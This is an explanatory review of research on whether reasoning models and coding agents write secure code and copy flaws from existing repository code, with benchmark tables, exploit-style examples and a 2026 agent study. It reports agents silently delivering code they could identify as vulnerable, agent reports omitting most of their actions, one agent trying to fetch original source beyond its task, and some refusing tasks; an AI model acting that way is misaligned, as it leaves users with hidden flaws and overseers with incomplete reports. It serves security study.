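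Finally, training could change the context-security gap without changing how strongly the model responds to context. The made-up Model B wrote insecure queries 2% of the time with secure related code and 45% of the time with insecure related code. If training tripled the odds of an insecure query in both contexts, the rates would rise to 6% and 71%, and the gap would grow from 43 points to 65. If training cut the odds to a third, the gap would shrink to 21 points. A smaller gap after training would be good for users whatever caused it, but it wouldn't by itself show that the model had become less influenced by insecure code.

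Better training tasks for this problem now exist. *AuraForge* (2026) turned real vulnerability fixes into 679 tasks with security tests that attack the code. These tests detected as many flaws as human-written tests and raised 83% fewer false alarms. Training on the tasks improved the function and security of the model's code, but using the tests as a reward for reinforcement learning remains future work.

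## Do reasoning models write more secure code than models without reasoning?

Reasoning models write more secure code on most tests, usually by a few percentage points. It is harder to tell how much of the difference comes from reasoning training, because a reasoning model and the most similar model without reasoning often differ in other ways.

### The Veracode tests

The broadest data come from Veracode, a company that sells tools for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. It therefore has a commercial interest in showing that AI-written code is insecure. Its benchmark has 80 tasks, five for each combination of four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four types of flaw:

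- SQL injection
- weak cryptographic algorithms
- cross-site scripting, in which a program puts a visitor's text into a web page without neutralising any code it contains
- log injection

In Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report*, each task is a single function with a gap, where a comment describes what the missing code should do. The prompt doesn't mention security. Veracode's static analyser then checks the completed code for the flaw that the task targets. Veracode doesn't run functional tests, but it checked a small subset by hand and found that the code was very rarely secure just because it failed to do the task.

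In October 2025, Veracode (2025) measured its highest pass rates to date, 72% for GPT-5 Mini and 70% for GPT-5. GPT-5-chat, OpenAI's version without reasoning, passed only 52%. Veracode suggests that reasoning works like an internal code review, in which the model discards insecure options before it answers. But reasoning alone can't explain OpenAI's lead, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash also reason before answering and passed only 59% and 51%. The other new models Veracode tested, from Anthropic, Qwen and xAI, scored between 49% and 55%.

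Later results were weaker. In Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did no better than the older GPT-4.1, within the margin of error. By July 2026, according to Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), GPT-5.5 led with 68%, and six of the 11 models on the leaderboard scored between 50% and 53%. Reasoning models averaged 56% and the others 51%, a difference of four tasks out of 80. Veracode's overall average of 56% is higher than its average for large, medium or small models (53%, 51% and 51%), so it probably calculated them from different sets of models.

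The scores cluster near 50% partly because models avoid some types of flaw much more often than others. In Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report*, the average pass rate was 83% for SQL injection and 87% for cryptography, but 15% for cross-site scripting and 12% for log injection. A model that always chose the safe query and the strong algorithm but never sanitised any text would score exactly 50%. To reach 72%, GPT-5 Mini must have passed at least 18 of the 40 tasks on cross-site scripting and log injection, where the average model passes about five.

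Veracode attributes the low scores on those two flaws to missing information, since a single function rarely shows which values an attacker could control. A model could still pass by neutralising every value as a precaution. GPT-5 Mini's higher score may therefore reflect more caution rather than better analysis of the code, and a developer could train a model to take this precaution whether or not the model uses reasoning.

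Veracode also suggests that OpenAI leads because it probably trained GPT-5 on security examples. Veracode infers this from OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5, which includes scores on hacking exercises. This is a guess, but comparing GPT-5 with GPT-5-chat can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two models may also differ in training.

### The same model with reasoning on and off

Some models can answer with or without writing out reasoning first, which allows a cleaner comparison. *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (Rawal, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) tested several of them on 792 tasks in six languages. Each task has functional and security tests, both of which run the code. The last column below is the share of working programs that failed a security test.

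| Model | Reasoning | Correct and secure | Correct but insecure | Insecure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Off | 43.3% | 12.6% | 23% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | On | 44.7% | 11.1% | 20% |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 18.6% | 9.5% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 22.4% | 9.6% | 30% |
| Qwen3-4B | Off | 18.8% | 9.2% | 33% |
| Qwen3-4B | On | 19.4% | 9.0% | 32% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Off | 10.8% | 10.1% | 48% |
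| Qwen3-1.7B | On | 11.6% | 9.9% | 46% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Off | 4.1% | 11.3% | 73% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | On | 6.8% | 9.6% | 59% |

With reasoning on, all five models wrote correct and secure code more often, by 0.6 to 3.8 points. Chance could explain most of the individual gains, but it is less likely to explain a gain in all five models.

The gains have different sources. Claude wrote working code about 56% of the time with or without reasoning, so its whole gain came from writing secure programs where it would otherwise have written insecure ones. Qwen3-8B wrote more working programs with reasoning on, but the number that worked and were insecure hardly changed. Both gains look like security improvements if only the correct-and-secure rate is considered.

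Rawal and colleagues also spread each task over three requests, in which the user adds features, changes their mind or asks for a tidier structure. Scores fell for almost every model. Reasoning still helped a little, raising Claude's average from 35.4% to 38.0% and Qwen3-8B's from 18.1% to 19.6%. But some reasoning models refused tasks in these conversations that they had completed when given in a single request. Claude Sonnet 4 did this most often, in 2.7% of cases.

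A hint can help more than reasoning. When the researchers added a short description of the relevant vulnerability and its remedy to the single request, GPT-4o's rate rose from 42.7% to 48.4%. This gain was larger than any in the table, even though GPT-4o doesn't reason before answering.

*Compared to What?* (Shaw, 2026) tested newer models on infrastructure-as-code, the files that software uses to set up cloud resources such as storage and networks automatically, and checked the output with three static scanners. On 60 simple tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had 13.2% fewer scanner findings per resource with reasoning on than with it off. Prompting it to think step by step made almost no difference. GPT-5 had 10.2% fewer findings at high reasoning effort, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even with reasoning, both models had more than three times as many findings per resource as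 human-written files of similar size.

Claude's improvement is hard to attribute to reasoning because the model did so little of it. On the simple tasks, it wrote a median of 29 tokens of reasoning, about a sentence or two, compared with 886 tokens of output. Some of the 13.2% improvement could also come from a difference in temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words. Anthropic's interface required a temperature of 1.0 with reasoning on, whereas Shaw had used 0.2 for the standard runs.

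In contrast, *A.S.E* (2025), a benchmark built from GitHub projects with published vulnerabilities, reports that models set to reason at length tended to do worse than those that answered directly. Its scores cover code quality and stability as well as security, so the lower scores don't necessarily mean that the code was less secure. Still, its tasks come from whole projects, which makes them closer to everyday work than Veracode's isolated functions.

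### Can an ordinary model catch up by doing more work?

A reasoning model uses more computation per answer than an ordinary one. A program can make an ordinary model do the same by calling it repeatedly. Saul, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SCGAgent*, built a program of this kind, which works as follows:

1. The model writes a first version of the code and a set of unit tests.
2. It predicts which CWE types might apply.
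3. The program looks up guidelines for those types, which the researchers wrote by hand. One of them, for example, is to check that an index is within bounds before using it on an array.
4. The model revises the code to follow each relevant guideline in turn.
5. After each revision, the program runs the unit tests. If one fails, the model decides whether the code or the test is at fault and rewrites it.

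They compared this with ordinary prompting on the 31 C tasks in CWEval. The table shows the share of programs that were both correct and secure.

| Model | Reasoning model | Plain request | With a security reminder | With SCGAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 57% | 64% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 54% | 61% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 61% | 62% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 61% | 69% | Not tested |
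| o1 | Yes | 61% | 65% | 67% |
| o4-mini | Yes | 67% | 75% | 70% |

The two DeepSeek models are useful to compare because the company built both on the same base model and gave R1 extensive reasoning training. On the 31 tasks here, they wrote working code about equally often, but R1's was secure more often. With so few tasks, however, a single task changes a model's score by over 3 percentage points. On the 792 tasks that Rawal and colleagues used, about 20% of each model's working code was insecure. More of R1's code worked, but that advantage disappeared when the researchers split the tasks into three requests.

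SCGAgent raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 61% to 76%, level with o4-mini after a security reminder. Saul and colleagues conclude that a workflow can provide the benefits of reasoning without the expensive training. Their breakdown suggests that much of the gain came from the guidelines. When the model revised its code using descriptions of the weaknesses it had predicted, it scored 59%, no better than with a plain request. Replacing the descriptions with guidelines raised the score to 70% but lowered the share of working code from 87% to 81%. The unit tests recovered most of that loss, but only when the model could rewrite faulty tests as well as faulty code.

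So the extra computation helped mainly when it came with specific security advice. The workflow also didn't help other models much. GPT-4o and o4-mini did worse with it than with a one-sentence reminder, apparently because their unit tests were less reliable.

### What models write before the code

If reasoning works like a code review, the written reasoning (the *trace*) should show models finding flaws and fixing them. In *SecReason*, Han, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined traces from six open models on 97 tasks from the CWEval benchmark and 76 from SecCodeBench. They searched each trace for words beginning with "secur" or "vulnerab" and ran security tests on the finished code.

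On CWEval, between 16.7% and 66.7% of the traces behind insecure programs mentioned security, depending on the model. The next table shows how often working programs were insecure, first overall and then only where the trace mentioned security. The second figure is calculated from percentages that Han and colleagues published.

| Model | Insecure share, all working programs | Insecure share where the trace mentions security |
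|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 36% | 50% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 35% | 21% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 26% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 21% | 18% |
| Kimi-K3 | 19% | 17% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 13% | 5% |

Five of the six models wrote safer code when they mentioned security, but the difference was often slight. The second column is based on small numbers of programs (for Qwen, 7 of 14), and models may mention security more often on tasks where the danger is obvious. The comparison therefore doesn't show that thinking about security made the code safer.

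One of the traces shows how a model can identify a risk and still fall to it. The task was to build a web address from a trusted domain and a prefix supplied by the user. A simplified version of the resulting code would be:

```python
def build_url(prefix):
    if not prefix or "/" in prefix:
        return None
    return "https://" + prefix + ".example.com"
```

An attacker can enter `evil.com#`. Browsers and other programs treat everything after the # as a position within a page, so the address leads to evil.com instead of the trusted domain. Early in its trace, the model listed # among the characters that a prefix must not contain. It then drafted a check that did not test for #, reviewed it, decided it was sufficient and delivered the code unchanged.

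The models normally draft code inside the trace. For five of the six models, more than 73% of the lines in the final code had appeared word for word in a draft. On average, the draft closest to the final answer ended between 45% and 89% of the way through the trace, which left the models hundreds or thousands of tokens in which to correct it.

Han and colleagues used this interval for a defence, a monitor that scans the draft as the model writes it. When a rule matches, the monitor inserts a warning that names the flaw and suggests a remedy. They tested it with two of the models on tasks where the unaided model had written vulnerable code. With rules they had calibrated beforehand, the monitor raised the share of runs ending in correct and secure code from below 15% to between 73% and 98%. These models could usually repair a flaw once it was pointed out, but they had not been finding it in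 their own review.

*Décalage* (Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues, 2026) tested much smaller models and found an even wider gap between the reasoning models stated and the code they wrote. Four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters wrote C++ functions from software requirements, explaining their reasoning in three to six steps before each function. Among functions whose explanation mentioned a check, the researchers' pattern search found no check in half when the prompt asked for secure code, and in two thirds when the prompt was neutral. One model described parsing a web page and scanning it for harmful content, then wrote a function that contained only comments and `return true`.

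The explanations were some evidence of whether the code contained a check. With the security prompt, 50% of functions had a recognised check if the explanation mentioned one, compared with 17% if it didn't. However, the pattern search can miss an unusual check, and it accepts any check, even one unrelated to the explanation. Three of the four models also had no special training in reasoning, so the study is more informative about explanations requested by a prompt than about the traces of a large reasoning model.

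### Teaching a model to reason about security

Reasoning models may write insecure code mainly because they don't routinely look for vulnerabilities, rather than because they don't know how to avoid them. *SecPI* tests this by training models to look for vulnerabilities without being told to. It used a language model to select 1,327 ordinary Python problems whose solutions could contain a vulnerability. DeepSeek-R1 then solved each problem with a prompt that told it to list the CWE types that might apply, draft the code, and check and revise the draft for each type. *SecPI* trained other reasoning models to produce the same reasoning traces and solutions without the security prompt.

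After this training, QwQ-32B wrote correct and secure code on 62.2% of CWEval attempts, up from 48.2%. On BaxBench, which tests web back ends, its score rose from about 18% to 22%. Across four models, the average gains were 9.3 points on CWEval and 2.3 on BaxBench. Scores on ordinary programming problems fell for some models, with changes ranging from −6.8 to +2 points.

The improvement carried over to languages and flaws outside the training data. All the training problems were in Python, but the models also improved in the other CWEval languages. A version of QwQ-32B trained only on injection flaws wrote safer code on tasks about memory errors, which suggests that it had learned a way of checking code, not just a list of fixes.

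The teacher model's reasoning also affected how much the trained models improved. They improved less when the prompt for generating traces told the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, exactly which weakness each problem involved, even though that prompt produced the most secure code when the researchers used it directly. The teacher had treated the named weakness as a requirement and skipped looking for it, so the traces contained no examples of that search.

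### Separating reasoning from training

A fair test of reasoning training would use one model before and after that training, with the trained version answering both with and without reasoning. If $S$ is the share of correct and secure programs, the total change splits into two parts:

$$S_{\text{after, on}} - S_{\text{before}} = [S_{\text{after, off}} - S_{\text{before}}] + [S_{\text{after, on}} - S_{\text{after, off}}]$$

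The first bracket is how training changed the answers the model gives without reasoning, and the second is what writing out the reasoning adds. Shaw measured only the second, as did Rawal and colleagues, and both found small gains. Their comparisons would not have shown whether reasoning training made the model's direct answers less secure. This is plausible because Yao and colleagues found that rewarding functional tests alone could sharply increase SQL injection.

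Comparing DeepSeek-R1 with V3 comes closer to measuring the combined effect of reasoning training and reasoning before answering, but V3 is a finished model with its own post-training, not simply R1 before reasoning training. GPT-5 and GPT-5-chat may differ in both of these factors and also in their training data.

Training on security data could improve code security more than reasoning does. In *SecPI*, about 1,300 examples of security reasoning raised one reasoning model's score by 14 points. Switching reasoning on raised the scores of the models that Rawal and colleagues tested by less than 4 points. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the comparison is only rough. Still, the *SecPI* result makes Veracode's guess about OpenAI more plausible, because it suggests that a developer wouldn't need much security data to produce a large lead. If correct, the guess would also help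 explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro, another reasoning model, scored 11 points below GPT-5 on the same test.

Letting a model reason before it answers probably makes its code a little more secure, and helps considerably more if the model has learned to look for vulnerabilities while it reasons. The evidence does not support the broader claim that reasoning training makes code more secure.

### Why this says little about copying

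These comparisons mostly measure how often models write insecure code when they have no existing code to copy. Veracode left surrounding code out of its tasks on the grounds that a model shown existing database queries would probably write new ones the same way.

The three-request tasks come closer to testing copying because the model's earlier code stays in its context. When the task was split up, Claude lost 6.7 points with reasoning and 7.9 without, while Qwen3-8B lost 2.8 with reasoning and 0.5 without. But Rawal and colleagues did not compare conversations where the earlier code was secure with those where it was insecure, so the losses could come from trouble handling changing requests as easily as from copied flaws.

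In principle, reasoning could make a model either less or more likely to copy insecure code, because the model predicts its code from text that includes its reasoning trace. If the model first writes that queries should use placeholders, it may be less likely to copy `find_order`, a function in the file that builds its query by joining strings. If it writes that the new function should follow `find_order`, it may be more likely to copy the flaw. The model may also copy the flaw into its first draft, and the traces that Han and colleagues studied suggest that much of a draft remains in the final code.

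## Do agents built on reasoning models still copy flaws from a repository?

Agents built on reasoning models still copy flaws from a repository. The most direct evidence comes from experiments published in November 2026, in which Sun and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave coding agents identical tasks in projects whose existing code was either secure or insecure. Every agent wrote secure code less often in the insecure projects, and in real C and C++ projects the average gap was 35 percentage points.

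The agents ran on five reasoning models from July to September 2026. Claude Code ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5, as well as GLM 5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Codex ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. In the main experiments, the prompts included no request for secure code and no advice on how to treat existing code.

### Writing a web application next to others

For one experiment, the researchers turned 24 small web applications from AutoBaxBench, a benchmark related to BaxBench, into 96 tasks by varying the web framework. One application, TemplateForge, stores text templates and lets a user import one from a file on the server. If it accepts any file path, an attacker can import a private file.

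The agent writes the application in a separate directory. In the control condition, the project contains no other applications. In the other conditions, up to five finished applications are in neighbouring directories. They use the same framework and are open to at least one of the same weakness types, but the new application doesn't depend on them.

The secure and insecure neighbours are the same programs with and without a set of security patches. The researchers had two models write candidate versions of each application, chose one and repaired it until it passed its functional tests. They then prepared a separate patch for each weakness. Each program still worked with all its patches removed.

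An agent's application counted as a success only if it passed every functional and security test. The path traversal tests used five kinds of malicious file path. An attack succeeded if the application read a planted file or wrote attacker-controlled content outside its folder.

### Filling a gap in a C or C++ project

The other experiment uses real projects, such as the video software FFmpeg and the document software Ghostscript. Its 20 tasks come from CyberGym, a collection of known memory-safety flaws. Each flaw comes with the developers' fix and an input that triggers it. The researchers prepared each task as follows:

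1. They cut out the region that the fix had changed and left a placeholder.
2. They described what the missing code should do, without mentioning the protection it needed.
3. They located code elsewhere in the project that performs a similar operation.
4. They made two versions of the project. In one, all of that similar code has the protection, and in the other, none of it does.

The agent fills the gap, and its code counts as secure if the project builds and doesn't crash on the known input. To check this design, the researchers tested the original flawed code and the developers' fix in both versions of each project. The flawed code crashed both times and the fix prevented the crash both times, so any difference in results between the two versions has to come from what the agent writes.

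### A missing check in OpenSC

One task comes from OpenSC, which is software for working with smart cards. The agent has to complete a function that sets up a new file on one kind of card, called SetCOS. The function takes the path of the parent folder and adds a two-byte file number to the end. OpenSC keeps each path in an array of fixed length, so the function should first check that there is room for two more bytes. Another file in the project does the same job for MyEID cards. Its central lines, simplified, are:

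```c
path = parent_path;

if (path.len >= MAX_PATH_SIZE - 2)    /* secure project only */
    return ERROR;

path.value[path.len++] = id / 256;
path.value[path.len++] = id % 256;
```

Without the check, a long parent path makes the last two lines write past the end of the array.

Sun and colleagues published transcripts of GPT-5.6 Sol working in each version of the project. Both times it searched the source files, found the MyEID function and wrote that it would use the same logic. It then produced the block without the check in the insecure project, where the exploit crashed the program, and with the check in the secure project, where the exploit failed. The agent's output described the secure edit as applying the MyEID block verbatim, so the safe result came from copying, as the unsafe one did.

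It was unclear how omissions would spread through induction heads, because a missing check leaves no insecure token for a model to repeat. The transcripts suggest that agents can reproduce an omission by reusing a whole block of code that lacks the check.

### How much the surrounding code mattered

The researchers ran three of the agents on the web tasks, with three attempts per task in each condition. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of correct and secure applications, compared with having no neighbours. Two entries (−3.5 and +2.8) follow from the published averages and gaps.

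| Model | Insecure neighbours | Secure neighbours | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.1 | +2.8 | 4.9 |
| GLM 5.3 | −4.5 | +1.4 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −3.5 | +9.0 | 12.5 |
| Average | −3.4 | +4.4 | 7.8 |

On average, good examples helped slightly more than bad ones hurt. But with 288 attempts per condition, the standard error of a single agent's change could be as large as 4 points, so none of the three declines is convincing alone. The average gap of 7.8 points is more reliable because its standard error is at most about 2.4 points.

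In the C and C++ projects, all five agents wrote secure code much less often when the similar code in the project was insecure. The drop ranged from 25 to 49 percentage points and averaged 35.4. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91% of attempts in the secure projects to 42% in the insecure ones.

Each of these percentages comes from 100 attempts, five at each of the 20 tasks. Repeated attempts at one task provide less information than attempts at different tasks. *SPLASH* (2026), a study of how to detect flaws in generated code, found that when GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5 wrote an insecure program, its other attempts at the same task usually had the problem too. Still, chance seems unlikely to explain gaps this large in the same direction for all five agents.

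GPT-5.6 Sol resembles the made-up Model B, which rarely wrote insecure code until the code around it was insecure. In *SPLASH*, only 8% of Sol's working programs across 80 tasks were insecure, compared with 6% for Claude Opus 5. But about a third of coding agents' working solutions in the same study were insecure, so the 8% isn't a reliable base rate for an agent working in a real project. Sol's results do suggest that a low rate of insecure code on an ordinary security benchmark is little assurance that a model won't copy flaws.

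Sun and colleagues attribute the larger gap in C and C++ to how much the task depends on existing code. An agent has to read the surrounding project to fill in missing C or C++ code, but it can write a web application such as TemplateForge without reading any neighbouring code. The scoring may also contribute, because the C and C++ tasks count only one flaw, while a web application fails if it has any one of several. An agent that would have made one of those mistakes anyway doesn't score any worse for copying another.

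These gaps are far larger than the 1 to 5.5 points that Wu and colleagues found in the BigVul experiment. Here the existing code did nearly the same job as the missing code, and the test for the flaw was an exploit rather than a language model's judgment. Both differences would tend to make copying easier to detect.

### Which flaws spread

When the researchers told agents to follow the style of the existing services, five neighbours influenced all three agents more than one neighbour did, increasing both the benefit of secure neighbours and the harm from insecure ones.

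The type of flaw mattered even more. In another version of the web experiment, giving the neighbours weaknesses that couldn't occur in the new application changed the results only slightly, and in no consistent direction. When the researchers gave otherwise secure neighbours a single type of flaw, that flaw became more common in the new code, particularly if it was path traversal, cross-site scripting, or poor protection of passwords and other credentials. The frequency of other flaws hardly changed.

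This result counts against the idea that the neighbouring code did harm merely by giving the agent more to read. It also narrows the Bayesian account of copying. If agents inferred from a query built by joining strings that the project's developers were generally careless, they should also have become more likely to write other kinds of flaw. They seem instead to have picked up how this project handles queries, passwords or file paths. However, a small general effect could have gone undetected, since even matching flaws had an effect of only a few points in this setting.

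### Asking agents to follow the style or be careful

Developers often want new code to look like the rest of the project. Sun and colleagues tested what happens when a prompt asks for this, and whether a warning can prevent the damage. They tried three additions:

- **Follow the style:** explore how the existing code is organised and follow the same structure and style.
- **Be careful:** take care when using existing code and don't bring in bugs from it.
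- **Security hint:** follow security best practices and avoid common vulnerabilities. This one doesn't mention existing code.

In the C and C++ projects, asking for consistent style widened the gap for every agent, and each kind of caution narrowed it.

| Added instruction | Gap between secure and insecure projects, range over five agents |
|---|---|
| None | 25 to 49 points |
| Follow the style | 39 to 55 points |
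| Be careful, or security hint | 11 to 32 points |

The warning about existing code worked better than the security hint for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, while the hint worked better for the other three agents. GLM 5.3 responded less than the others to instructions about existing code.

With the security hint, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in every attempt in the secure projects and in 68% of attempts in the insecure ones. The gap between the two fell from 49 points to 32, but this overstates how well the hint counteracted copying. The gap shrank partly because the score in the secure projects could rise by only 9 points. The hint removed all 9 failures per 100 attempts in those projects, but only 26 of the 58 in the insecure ones.

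The web tasks followed a similar pattern. When the prompt asked for consistent style, the loss from insecure neighbours rose from 4.5 to 9 points for GLM 5.3. Compared with no instruction, the warning brought Claude Opus 5 back to the level it had reached without neighbours, helped GLM 5.3 somewhat and made no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol. The effect may be weak partly because the warning begins by telling the agent that other services exist and where to find them. An agent that would have ignored the neighbours might then read them.

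Caution also reduced the benefit of secure neighbours, compared with asking for consistent style. A simple model shows why this is likely to happen. Suppose an agent takes the security-relevant lines from existing code in a share $w$ of its attempts and otherwise writes its own, which are secure with probability $b$. Then

$$S(C^{+}) = w + (1-w)\,b \qquad\qquad S(C^{-}) = (1-w)\,b$$

Secure neighbouring code adds $w(1-b)$ to the score, and insecure neighbouring code subtracts $wb$. If $b$ is 60% and $w$ is 20%, the score is 68% with secure neighbouring code and 48% with insecure. A warning that halves $w$ raises the insecure case to 54% but lowers the secure case to 64%, because the agent copies fewer safeguards as well as fewer flaws.

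To benefit from copying without the harm, an agent would have to judge each example before using it and copy secure code more often than insecure code. Telling an agent to be careful doesn't tell it which examples are insecure. The researchers conclude that caution makes agents rely less on existing code overall, without filtering out the insecure parts.

The security hint greatly improved the applications that agents wrote without neighbours, so it raised $b$. That alone would explain why secure neighbours added little or nothing once the prompt included the hint. But raising $b$ without changing $w$ would have increased the harm from insecure neighbours, and the harm decreased. So the hint probably also made agents less likely to copy insecure code. Even with the hint, all three agents did worse with insecure neighbours than with none.

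### Can agents find the flaws they copied?

Sun and colleagues took the vulnerable code that three of the agents had written in the insecure C and C++ projects and continued each conversation in two separate ways. In one, they asked the agent to review the code it had just written and say whether it had any bugs. In the other, they asked why it had written the code that way. They graded the answers by hand. A review counted only if it identified the specific flaw, and an explanation counted only if it explicitly said that the code followed code elsewhere in the project with a similar flaw.

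| Answer | GPT-6 Astra | GLM 5.3 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review identified the flaw | 75.8% | 69.7% | 64.2% | 69.9% |
| Explanation cited a similarly flawed place | 78.8% | 75.8% | 75.0% | 76.5% |

The percentages look like fractions of about 30 programs per agent, so the differences between agents mean little.

The agents seldom mentioned the flaw unprompted. Two language models checked for such mentions in the final message of each run that produced a vulnerable program. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned the flaw in 11.8% of these messages and Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, while the other three agents never did.

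Other researchers have seen the same difference between reviewing and writing. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed 89 of their own programs that a mathematical solver had proved vulnerable, and flagged 70 (78.7%). In *SoK: AI Secure Code Generation*, Wu and colleagues call this a "knowledge–actuation gap", because models have usually learned the relevant security concepts but often fail to apply them when they must produce working code.

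A review prompt is also a hint that there may be something to find. It would help to know how often the agents report the same flaw in code that doesn't have it, because a reviewer that lists every possible memory error would find most real ones and still be of limited use.

### Deference to convention, or a reason made up afterwards?

Sun and colleagues suggest that agents put consistency with the repository ahead of security. There is good evidence that the agents followed the existing code. The two versions in each pair differed only in the similar code, so comparing them shows this without relying on anything the agents said. In the OpenSC transcripts, GPT-5.6 Sol also named the MyEID function before making its edit.

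Agents cited insecure surrounding code in their explanations about as often as the test results would predict. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote vulnerable code in 58 of 100 attempts in the insecure projects and in 9 of 100 in the secure ones, so about 49 of the 58, or 84%, depended on the surrounding code being insecure. The three agents that had to explain themselves cited such code 76.5% of the time. The comparison is rough because GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't one of the three, and the other agents had smaller gaps between insecure and secure projects.

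It is much less clear that the agents noticed the danger and accepted it for the sake of consistency. A model's later explanation may not describe what produced its output. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested this on text classification in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They asked ten models to edit a text just enough to change their own classification of it, then checked whether the classification changed. Larger models succeeded much more often, but the researchers concluded that people should test such explanations instead of assuming they are reliable. The models in the study were older and smaller than the coding agents here.

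A more ordinary explanation is that the agent reused a working block without examining it, and found the missing check only when someone asked it to look for bugs. The lack of warnings fits this explanation, but it is weak evidence because agents leave most of their work out of their final messages. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) studied 5,851 real sessions and found that an agent's report mentioned about one action in eleven. The clearest cases of deference are the few in which a Claude agent warned the user, because it knew about the flaw and delivered the code anyway.

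Copying a project's existing pattern can also be sensible. If none of the similar functions in a C project checks a length, the code that calls them may already ensure the length is valid. But Sun and colleagues used only tasks where the repository contained enough information to identify and fix the flaw. The agents could therefore have found out that the check was necessary, though they might have had to read well beyond the function they were imitating.

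Reasoning traces could help settle the question by showing whether an agent mentions the missing check before it writes the code, but the researchers could read them only for GLM 5.3 because the other agents' reasoning was encrypted or otherwise unavailable. Asking the same two questions about code from the secure projects would also help. If agents cite existing code just as often there, the explanation describes how they normally work and doesn't imply that they decided to sacrifice security.

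### What the experiments leave uncertain

The C and C++ tasks don't represent ordinary programming. Of the 1,507 flaws in CyberGym, 804 had a fix confined to one function, and 253 of those had similar code elsewhere in the project. The researchers reviewed about 50 of the 253 by hand and kept 20. An agent writing code unlike anything else in the project has less to copy, so the 35-point gap shouldn't be applied to all the code agents write. The similar code was also either all secure or all insecure, while many real projects contain a mixture.

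The only functional check in this experiment was whether the project built, so a function that returned immediately could count as secure. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) describes how much a weak check can matter when agents repair flaws. Researchers at Northwestern University tested agents on 112 real security bugs. Of the patches from Claude Opus 4.7 that stopped the crash, a third still failed the tests that the project's maintainers had written for the fix.

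If a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's apparently secure code were broken in the same way in both kinds of project, its scores would fall from 91% and 42% to about 61% and 28%, and the gap would shrink from 49 points to 33. If broken code were more common in one kind of project, the true gap could be smaller or larger than that. The web experiment avoids this problem because it uses full functional tests.

The C and C++ experiment also lacks a neutral baseline, so it can't show how much of the gap is harm from bad examples and how much is help from good ones. In the web experiment, harm from bad examples made up a little under half of the gap, but the split may differ in C and C++.

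Some agents may have remembered the original projects from training. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to retrieve the original source code in half of its attempts but failed because the test environment had no network access. In 64% of GLM 5.3's reasoning traces, the agent said it was recalling the original code, though nobody could check how accurately. Such memory would tend to make an agent write the same code in both versions of a project, so it is more likely to have hidden some copying than to have created it.

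The study's main limitation in judging the effect of reasoning training is that every model tested had it. The researchers also ran each model at only one reasoning setting. The results show that models still copy flaws after reasoning training, even leading models from 2026. Determining whether the training made copying weaker or stronger would require a comparable agent without it. The study is less than a month old and seems to have no published replication yet. The researchers have released their tasks and evaluation software, so others can run the same tests on newer models.

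### Do copied flaws build up over time?

Once a project accepts insecure code, later agents may use it as an example. Sun and colleagues argue that this could create a cycle in which each copied flaw makes the next one more likely. A single careless contributor, whether a person or a weaker model, could then introduce flaws that much better agents copy. Their finding that five neighbours had more influence than one supports the idea of a cycle, but they tested only one round of writing.

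Some arithmetic suggests how far the cycle might go. Suppose agents write an insecure function with probability $p_0$ when all the similar code is secure, and the risk rises in proportion to $x$, the share of similar code that is insecure. With a context-security gap of $G$, the risk is $p_0 + Gx$. If nobody fixes anything, the insecure share eventually settles where new code is exactly as insecure as old code:

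$$x^{*} = \frac{p_0}{1-G}$$

For GPT-5.6 Sol in the C and C++ projects, $p_0$ is 9% and $G$ is 0.49, so $x^{*}$ is about 18%. Copying would roughly double the long-run share of insecure code but would not make the whole project insecure. If a project started above 18%, its insecure share would fall, although the number of flaws would keep growing.

This calculation's weak point is its assumption that risk rises in proportion to the share of insecure code. The experiment can't confirm this, because none of the C and C++ projects mixed secure and insecure versions of the similar code. If a few insecure examples cause most of the increase in risk, the share would settle at a higher level. The calculation also treats tasks chosen for their known flaws as typical.

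Evidence from real projects is consistent with a build-up of flaws but doesn't show whether agents copy them. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, ran the static analyser Semgrep on projects before and after each commit (a saved set of changes). Vibe-coded commits, where the agent wrote the code, introduced 0.47 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for commits by humans alone. Both kinds introduced more vulnerabilities than they fixed. The agents may have copied flaws from the existing code or written them without any example, and people may give agents different tasks from the ones they do themselves.

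*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) followed agents over several changes, but looked at ordinary functions rather than security. Agents did worse when they built on their own earlier changes than when they built on code by human developers, and the drop grew with each inherited change. The drop came mostly from earlier changes that had left tests failing. A project's tests can reveal that kind of problem, but a copied vulnerability may pass them all and stay in the code for the next agent to copy.

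Sun and colleagues recommend that developers fix known vulnerabilities before giving an agent new work in the same code, and add a security reminder to the prompt. They suggest that agent software include a review after the code is written. They also propose that model developers train on many tasks with vulnerable existing code, so that the model learns when to depart from it.

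## How much does it matter which existing code the model is shown?

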